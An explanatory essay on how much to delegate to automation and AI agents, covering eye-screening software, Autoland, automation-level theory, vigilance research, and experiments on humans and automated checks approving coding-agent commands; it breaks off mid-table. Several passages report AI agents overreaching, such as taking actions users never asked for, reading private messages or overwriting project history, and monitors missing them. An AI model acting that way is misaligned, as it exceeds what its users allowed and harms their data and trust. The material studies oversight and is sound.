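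*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed their eyes had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. Experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results.

The researchers had set their targets before the trial, and the software met both of them:

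| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with more than mild disease whom the software detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Patients without it whom the software cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software also produced a result for 96% of the patients whose images the experts could grade. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company paid for the trial. But the fixed targets and outside graders left less room for bias than is usual when a company evaluates its own product.

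The trial tested the full arrangement, with inexperienced staff and no specialist. Testing the software on a set of excellent photographs would have shown much less about whether a clinic could rely on it.

Results outside trials have been more mixed. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The systems detected between 51% and 86% of the patients who had disease. A good result for one product is therefore weak evidence that another will perform well, even when both do the same narrow job.

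Poor photographs can also put patients outside the limits. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that when Google tried a different eye-screening system in Thai clinics, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Some clinics could not darken the room properly. Rejecting a blurred picture is safer than guessing, but the patient may then have to make the trip to a specialist that the software was meant to prevent.

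AI eye exams can improve access as well as accuracy, which matters because many people with diabetes never get tested. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate AI eye exam or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Software that misses some disease can still find more of it than a specialist whom most patients never see. This is a good reason to delegate where specialists are scarce or hard to reach, but a weaker one in a clinic with an eye doctor on site.

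### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system for light aircraft, has an even narrower purpose. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. US regulators first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

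Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland switched itself on. Flying's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* reports that the pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The Federal Aviation Administration told ABC News that the pilot had also lost contact with air traffic control (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). The aircraft landed, and no one was injured.

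Autoland can be worth using even if it flies worse than a pilot. If the only pilot is unconscious, the plane will almost certainly crash without Autoland, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people on board. In the Denver landing, however, two trained pilots were available and could have switched the system off. The landing showed that Autoland works in a real emergency, but one landing cannot show how often it will work or whether the pilots were right to leave it on.

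### Can anyone fix the limits of a general-purpose agent?

The main objection to fully delegating work to AI agents is that nobody can write limits that are both narrow enough to test and broad enough to be useful. An eye camera and an emergency landing system each have one job, but people use agents because the jobs vary.

The difficulty would appear if the online shop wanted its coding agent to fix discount bugs and refund affected customers without anyone approving or watching its work.

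| Limit | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the discount code | File permissions | The checkout uses that code, so a bad change stops all sales |
| Refund no more than £50 per order | The payment tool | The agent refunds 5,000 customers who were owed nothing |
| Stop if the case is unusual | The agent's own judgement | The agent does not recognise that the case is unusual |

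Software outside the agent can enforce the first two limits, however poorly the agent reasons. They restrict what the agent can do, and the shop could tighten them by capping the total value of refunds or testing the checkout automatically before a fix goes live. Such automated checks can sometimes replace human approval. The third limit depends on the situation, and it works only if the agent recognizes when it can't handle one. Doctronic's prescription software has the same weakness when it doesn't have access to a patient's blood test.

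Supporters of full delegation can reply that city driving is open-ended too. Nobody wrote a list of everything that might step into the road in San Francisco, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers do. This is possible partly because a car on a city street can usually slow down or stop when it is unsure. Many agents could do the same. A half-finished bug fix on a test copy of the site, for example, harms nobody. The shop could delegate a fairly varied job as long as stopping is safe at every step and the agent's reach is small.

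That makes the objection less serious, but the agent still has to detect when it should stop. Waymo's cars could have stayed out of the closed freeway lanes only if they had detected that the lanes were closed.

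## The case for setting the level separately for each function

A shop that doubts its agent can recognise an unusual refund can still automate the rest of the process. The agent could find the affected orders and calculate the amounts, an employee could decide the odd cases, and the payment tool could send the money. Supporters of this approach think that no single level of autonomy suits a whole system. Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are different jobs, and a system can be excellent at one and poor at another. Users of coding agents already divide the work in a similar way, keeping most of the planning decisions and leaving most of the execution to the agent.

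### A procedure for choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues, who separated these four functions in 2000, also gave designers a procedure for setting a level for each one:

1. Propose a level of automation for each function.
2. Work out how those levels will affect the people involved. The main things to check are their workload, their situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), whether they will check the system less than they should, and whether they will lose their own skills. If the effects are bad, change the levels and check again.
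3. Check how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, then adjust the levels once more.

It makes sense to check the effect on people before reliability, though many engineers would do the reverse. Even a very reliable system eventually fails, and by then its operator may have forgotten how to do the job.

Parasuraman and colleagues used air traffic control as an example. They would accept a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable. They would allow high levels of automation in choosing an action only when the risk was low. Otherwise the computer could suggest an action, but the controller would decide. They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, such as when an aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground.

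The procedure lists what to check but not how to weigh the results. Suppose a new tool halves a controller's workload but makes the controller slower to notice a fault. To decide whether that is a good trade, the designer still needs to know how large each effect is likely to be.

### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for this trade-off in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within one function, or if its automation extended to a later function. To see what happened after a failure, they used experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand.

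Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the results and calculated correlations between the ranks. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
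| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Human factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The correlations show the direction and consistency of the effects but not their size, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. The workload result was also just short of statistical significance.

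The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of the situation and so are better prepared to take over.

The evidence for this boundary is thin, though it would give designers a convenient place to stop automating. The researchers identified it in a follow-up analysis, and only two of the six experiments seem to have measured how well people performed the task manually after the automation failed. Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) offers some support from a flight simulation. When the computer located and identified the target but left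 the weapon release to the pilot, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

Onnasch and colleagues also doubted the popular advice that medium levels of automation are best. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk along with its benefits, even at low levels. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people must be able to take over.

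Designers often have to choose between automating one function fully and automating several partly. A hospital, for example, might want to compare software that fully automates a diagnosis with software that gives modest help with both the diagnosis and the treatment. The method Onnasch and colleagues used cannot rank either as more automated than the other, and none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

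### The dispute over real control rooms

Most participants in those experiments were students who had practised the task only briefly. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Eight crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the fault or reduce their workload. It increased their situation awareness, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction.

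Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this was the wrong test. The valve had failed, but the computer that guided the crews through the procedure had kept working, so it may well have helped them. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, not what they were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also had not measured routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure. The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the plant at higher degrees of automation.

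The objections about the questionnaire and the number of crews are strong. The objection about the valve is weaker, because automation often works as designed while something it depends on is broken. The software at the imaginary Clinic A worked as designed when it summarised a patient's record without the blood test. A theory that covers only cases where the automation itself fails would leave out many real accidents.

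Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had already pointed out, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that little of the 2014 evidence came from professionals. Four of the 18 experiments used air traffic controllers, airline pilots or military personnel. Of these four, only the experiment with pilots found that more automation improved routine performance. The experiment with controllers was the only one to test what happened after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. But some of the four were tiny, including one with six participants, so their null results are weak evidence too.

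Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to complex workplaces. For AI agents, it matters which group their users resemble. Someone who starts supervising an agent after a short tutorial is probably closer to the students than to a nuclear crew that trains together in a simulator. An experienced developer is somewhere in between, with expert knowledge of the code but little practice taking over when an agent fails.

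### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, so a product can be high on both. He thinks designers have been wrong to assume that the two must trade off, as they do on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where a computer can gain control only if the person loses some.

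| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

A phone camera sets the exposure, focuses and corrects for a shaking hand, so an unskilled person can take a sharp picture. The photographer still chooses what to photograph and when, sees a preview, and can tap the screen to focus on something else. An airbag gives its user no control, which is the right design because it has to open in a fraction of a second.

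The camera is a good example of Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can coexist, but partly because the camera and the photographer control different functions. The camera has nearly all the control over exposure and the photographer has nearly all the control over the subject, so averaging the two makes both automation and human control look high. The focus button is better evidence for the claim, since the camera focuses automatically and the photographer can still overrule it.

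That button works because the photographer can see at once that the wrong face is in focus, and a bad photograph usually does no harm. An agent that emails customers could have an equally prominent override, but its user might not learn about a mistake until customers complained. To give the user the same kind of control, the designer would have to provide a preview of the emails and some way to spot a bad one among hundreds.

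### Automation that changes with the workload

A level of automation that suits a quiet period may be wrong when the workload rises. Adaptive automation changes the level during the work, usually by taking over more tasks when a person is overloaded and giving them back when the person has time. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers fixing its type and level in advance.

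Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while a computer monitored its engines. Halfway through, some of them monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the computer took over again, they were better at detecting its failures.

The benefit of automation depends on the function. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes a simulation that could automate any of the four functions in turn. The researchers hoped to trigger the automation by measuring how well controllers understood the traffic. In similar work published in 2005, Kaber and colleagues found that people adapted better to changing automation when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This fits the idea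 that mental work is harder to pass back and forth between a person and a machine than physical work.

Each change needs a trigger. Researchers have tried using brain activity, heart rate and task performance, and *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews the methods for classifying an operator's state and the problems that remain. A simple trigger can also make control switch back and forth. If the computer takes over a task when the operator is busy, the operator becomes less busy, so the computer returns the task and the operator is overloaded again.

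The more serious problem is that people may not know who is in charge. If the computer changes the level by itself, an operator might wait for it to act just after it has handed the job back. The Air Inter crew near Strasbourg misread a mode that one of them had probably selected, and a system that selects its own modes gives people even more to keep track of. Letting the operator change the level avoids some of this confusion but adds a decision at the busiest moment.

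Adapting the wrong thing is also a danger with AI agents. If the software stopped asking for approval whenever requests piled up, it would remove the check just when the agent was doing the most. It would usually be safer for the agent to work more slowly or gather more of the information the reviewer needs.

### Are levels useful at all?

Some critics would abandon level scales altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that levels of autonomy had not helped designers much and had drawn attention to the machine and away from its work with people. The board recommended that the department stop using the levels and state explicitly which decisions belong to people and which to computers, allowing this division to change during a mission. For example, a drone might fly itself to an area but depend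 on several people once it arrived.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that a single scale mixes two different things, a machine's ability to look after itself and its freedom to choose what it does. A machine can have one without the other. They also object to treating autonomy as a fixed property of a machine, because a robot that copes alone in a warehouse may need constant help in a car park.

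Practitioners have had mixed experiences with automation levels too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines trained their pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and these combinations can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

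Using four scales instead of one answers part of this criticism, but Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical of that too. They worry that researchers who add a scale for each function or component, and then let the levels change with the circumstances, will end up describing each system individually and be unable to predict anything about the next one.

David Kaber, who has studied automation levels for decades, cites SAE International's adoption of such levels for cars as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE levels leave out features such as automatic emergency braking, which also control the car. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model can make it more helpful to designers.

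The two sides are partly discussing different uses of levels. Levels work well for assigning duties, such as watching the road, once someone has designed a system. But an engineer has to run tests to find out how quickly a driver will notice a stopped lorry.

### Setting the levels for a pricing agent

Suppose the online shop sells 2,000 products, and an employee, the buyer, revises the prices every week. The shop wants an AI agent to do most of this work. These details are invented, but the procedure is the one Parasuraman and colleagues proposed.

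Under the proposed levels of automation, the agent will collect sales figures, stock levels and competitors' prices, forecast demand, and suggest a new price for every product. The buyer will approve each price, and software will publish it.

Approving 2,000 price changes a week at one minute each would take the buyer 33 hours, so the buyer would soon start accepting prices without checking them. The shop therefore lets the agent decide changes of up to 5% by itself and sends the buyer only the larger ones, about 40 a week. For a few of those, the buyer sets a price before seeing the agent's suggestion, to stay in practice.

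The right level for each function depends partly on how reliable the AI is and what its errors cost. If one in 500 small price changes is wrong and each mistake costs £20, the shop makes about four mistakes a week and loses £80, far less than it would cost to review every change. But if the agent offered a £200 coat for £20, hundreds of customers might order it before anyone noticed, and the shop might have to honour the sales. Restoring the old price takes seconds, but it doesn't cancel the orders. The price tool should reject any price below what the shop paid for the product.

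The shop won't learn much from published tests about how well this arrangement would work. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) reviewed the tests of AI systems that analyse data. Most covered either assistants that follow a person's instructions or agents that work entirely alone, with little in between. They also concentrated on tasks with a set goal, such as building a model to predict a given number, and rarely checked whether a system could work out what a business needed. The shop would have to run its own trial, perhaps by having the agent suggest prices for a month without publishing them.

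After these checks, the levels might look like this:

| Function | Level of automation | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Full, but the agent must report any missing data | Chooses the sources |
| Analysing it | High | Compares a sample of forecasts with actual sales each week |
| Choosing small changes | High: the agent decides and reports (level 7 of 10) | Reads a weekly summary |
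| Choosing large changes | Medium: the agent suggests and the buyer approves (level 5 of 10) | Accepts, rejects or changes each price |
| Carrying them out | Full, within limits that the price tool enforces | Can restore the old prices |

For small changes, the agent crosses the boundary between analysing and choosing, despite the warning from Onnasch and colleagues. That is reasonable here because nobody has to take over in a hurry if the agent breaks down. Last week's prices stay on the site.

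The table would still have two weaknesses. Ten weekly cuts of 5% would lower a price by 40% without the buyer approving any of them, so the price tool should also limit the total change over several months. The buyer decides all the large changes, but the agent's forecasts determine which products reach the buyer's list. If the agent failed to predict that demand for umbrellas would double, the buyer would never see the price rise that the shop should have made.

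## Whether people can keep watching a system that is usually right

The online shop's buyer has about 40 large price changes to approve each week, and nearly all of them will be sensible. Like a physician approving prescription renewals or a developer approving an agent's commands, the buyer has to catch the rare bad item among many good ones. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this.

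### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators kept missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why. His clock test, published in 1948, reproduced the monotony of the job. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They detected far fewer double steps by the end of the first half hour, and their performance then declined more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

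Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company is unlikely to solve the problem by reminding its reviewers to read carefully.

### Two ways to miss more

A reviewer may miss more dangerous commands because they can no longer tell them from harmless ones, or because they have become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each command looks more or less dangerous to the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d', is how far apart dangerous and harmless commands look on average. The response criterion is how dangerous a command has to look before the reviewer refuses it.

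Sensitivity is d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms). Hits are the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer refuses (the catch rate), and false alarms are the share of harmless commands that they refuse. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. If d' is zero, the reviewer refuses dangerous and harmless commands equally often, which is no better than chance. The simplest measure of the criterion is −z(false alarms), its distance above the average harmless command.

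In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. Anthropic did not report the participants' false alarms, so the false-alarm figures below are assumptions.

| | Hits | False alarms (assumed) | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |
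| Later, if false alarms fall too | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.58 |

If false alarms stay at 3%, the reviewers have nearly lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If false alarms fall to 0.5%, the reviewers can distinguish them as well as before, and only their criterion for objecting has moved. The same number of dangerous commands get through either way, but the remedies differ. Reviewers who have lost sensitivity may need a rest or clearer information, while those whose criterion has moved need a reason to object more often, which will also lead them to refuse more harmless commands.

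Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people watching for signals become more reluctant to report them over time or lose sensitivity to them. Reviews in the 1970s found that reluctance nearly always increased, but sensitivity fell only in certain tasks. Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

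A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that this loss of sensitivity was much more common. It covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and sensitivity declined in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, calculated as the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by a measure of the variability in the results.

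This evidence is hard to interpret because people in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which people had to respond to words for four-legged creatures. Decoys, such as words for creatures without four legs, drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers pooled all the words, but comparing the targets with the decoys alone showed only a shift in the criterion.

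Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured losses are artefacts of this kind, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. They also raise the simpler possibility that people sometimes stop looking. Someone daydreaming neither reports targets nor raises false alarms, which in the data looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

### Why people detect less over time

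One explanation for the decline in attention is that people have a limited supply of it, and the task uses it up faster than the mind can replace it. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks and lack of sleep made the decline worse.

Other researchers blame boredom. People watching for something that rarely happens have little to think about, so their minds wander. They report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and in some studies they did better when the task was made more varied or engaging. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reviewer should have more or less to do. One study found that performance clearly declined over time under both light and heavy mental demands, but not under moderate ones. That would reconcile the two explanations, but later studies have not always found the same effect.

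A third explanation is that people learn what to expect. Observers tend to overestimate at first how many targets there will be, then adjust until they report targets about as often as targets occur. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this as a major cause of the stricter criterion. This explanation makes the decrement look fairly reasonable, because a developer who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row has good grounds for thinking the next one will be harmless too.

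These explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. But the explanations imply different remedies. Shorter shifts should help if people's attention runs out, and deliberately planting errors for them to find should help if they have stopped expecting any.

### Rare targets and a million mammograms

The rarity of targets also affects detection, separately from how long people have been watching. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity did not fall during the session.

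The argument against the middle levels of automation depends on the claim that people catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. The experiment with discs supports this claim, but it cannot show how much smaller that share would be for a driver or a developer.

The best evidence from real work is more encouraging. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 specialists as they read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women. The specialists worked at their own pace and chose when to take breaks, and the study tracked how their performance changed over as many as 200 women in a row.

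| | At the start | At the 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 74 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Cancers detected | No significant change | No significant change |

The specialists became faster and raised fewer false alarms without detecting measurably fewer cancers. Most of them took more than two hours to review 200 women's cases. Their sensitivity held steady while their criterion became stricter, much as in the last row of the hypothetical calculation above, but here the stricter criterion did not seem to make them miss more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists were recalling so many women at first that a stricter criterion mostly excluded those with very slight signs of cancer.

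These data were observational, but differences between the early and late cases in a batch cannot explain the trend. In half of the original trial, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went. The result for cancers is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. That interval is for each extra five women, and over 200 women it still allows for a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer. A Norwegian study of about 610,000 women did find a small decline, with 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases and 19% fewer false recalls.

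So the vigilance decrement is not inevitable. But a mammogram reader has years of training, looks directly at the evidence, and has no other task at the time, whereas an approval prompt usually interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) focused on that difference in an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. The experiment had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. They also had to catch any faults the computer missed.

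For some people, the computer detected a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the computer's failures. When watching the systems was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

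The vigilance decrement can set in when people have nothing else to do, whereas the complacency in this experiment appeared only when they were busy. The participants may also have been acting reasonably, since someone with three jobs has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the one a computer is already doing. We can't call that complacency from a low detection rate alone, because we would also need to know how much checking the computer's reliability warranted.

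Most people who supervise a coding agent are in the busy condition. They may be writing other code, answering messages or running several agents at once. After an agent has performed consistently for 20 minutes, they have the same reason to look elsewhere.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

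A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users reject with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject, so people clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But a user might reject a safe plan because they would rather build something else. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users catch problems, and the gap between the two figures reflects their preferences as well as their attention.

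To measure the catch rate, Anthropic needed commands it knew to be bad. In August 2026 it published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

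The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

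The 17% is more surprising than the fall to 5%, which has been attributed to fatigue. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

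Anthropic also reports how often only one side caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the results:

| | Check blocked it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A common argument for keeping a person as well as an automated check is that they will make different mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. If the cases were independent of each other, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The most likely explanation is that some of the commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful.

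Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if the person's mistakes had been independent of the check's, the share would have reached only about 90.5%, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. Overlapping mistakes would matter more if the human reviewers were better. They might be better if the check handled routine commands and sent people only a few doubtful ones, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

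### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why automated review was becoming the default for most individual and team subscribers. The gap is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. A bigger concern is that paid testers may not behave like ordinary users. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a deleted file and knew less about what a given command would destroy. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

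Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work. The figures also leave out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

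The automated check does worse on the agent's own mistakes than on the commands in the experiment. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's tests. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to clean up some proposed changes without realising that Claude would overwrite the project's history.

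Anthropic says the check cannot replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and it still recommends that users review changes to critical systems themselves. This fits the experiment's results only if careful review is very different from what the testers did.

Many users were not reviewing commands carefully anyway, so for them an imperfect automated check replaced almost no careful review. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had set up rules that let it run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Frequent prompts had led these users to avoid being asked.

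### Ordinary users and an overreaching assistant

People did much better in a smaller experiment in August 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 overreached, for example by reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

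Yan compared three arrangements. The first group had to approve each action. For the second group, an AI model let through eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions to the person, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

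| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were for overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach refused when the system asked | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gave similar results.

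The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known that in advance, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious choice. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

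People in Yan's study caught more than half of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Research on rare targets suggests this may be because bad actions were more common in Yan's study. They made up 7 of 18 actions there, while Anthropic's testers saw only one among what could be dozens of prompts. Yan's data allow a rough test of this explanation. Under automated review, 7 of every 10 prompts concerned a bad action, compared with 7 of 18 when people had to review every action. If frequent bad actions made people more suspicious, they should have refused more under automated review, but they refused slightly fewer.

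This is evidence against frequency as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out. People may respond to the difference between 2% and 39% but not to that between 39% and 70%. The groups also differed in other ways, and some people under automated review may have assumed the AI had already removed the worst actions.

The wording of the prompts seems at least as important. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. Most people have an opinion about whether strangers should know they are away from home, but a shell command can be dangerous without looking dangerous. Yan's sessions were also short, averaging about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, and participants had no other work to return to.

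Not every approval in Yan's study was necessarily a lapse of attention, either. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call. They may have read the prompt carefully and thought calling was a good idea. Excluding the phone call, this group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

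### A model in which more prompts reduce safety

If each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, there should be a point beyond which asking more often does more harm than good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. Simple rules and an AI model scored 125 possible agent actions for risk, and any action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first C prompts. After that, each prompt makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%:

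reliability after n prompts = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C set at 25, for example, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards. A low threshold sends nearly everything to a reviewer who soon tires, while a high one lets dangerous actions through without any review. The best setting lies between them:

| Prompts before the reviewer tires (C) | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
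|---|---|---|---|
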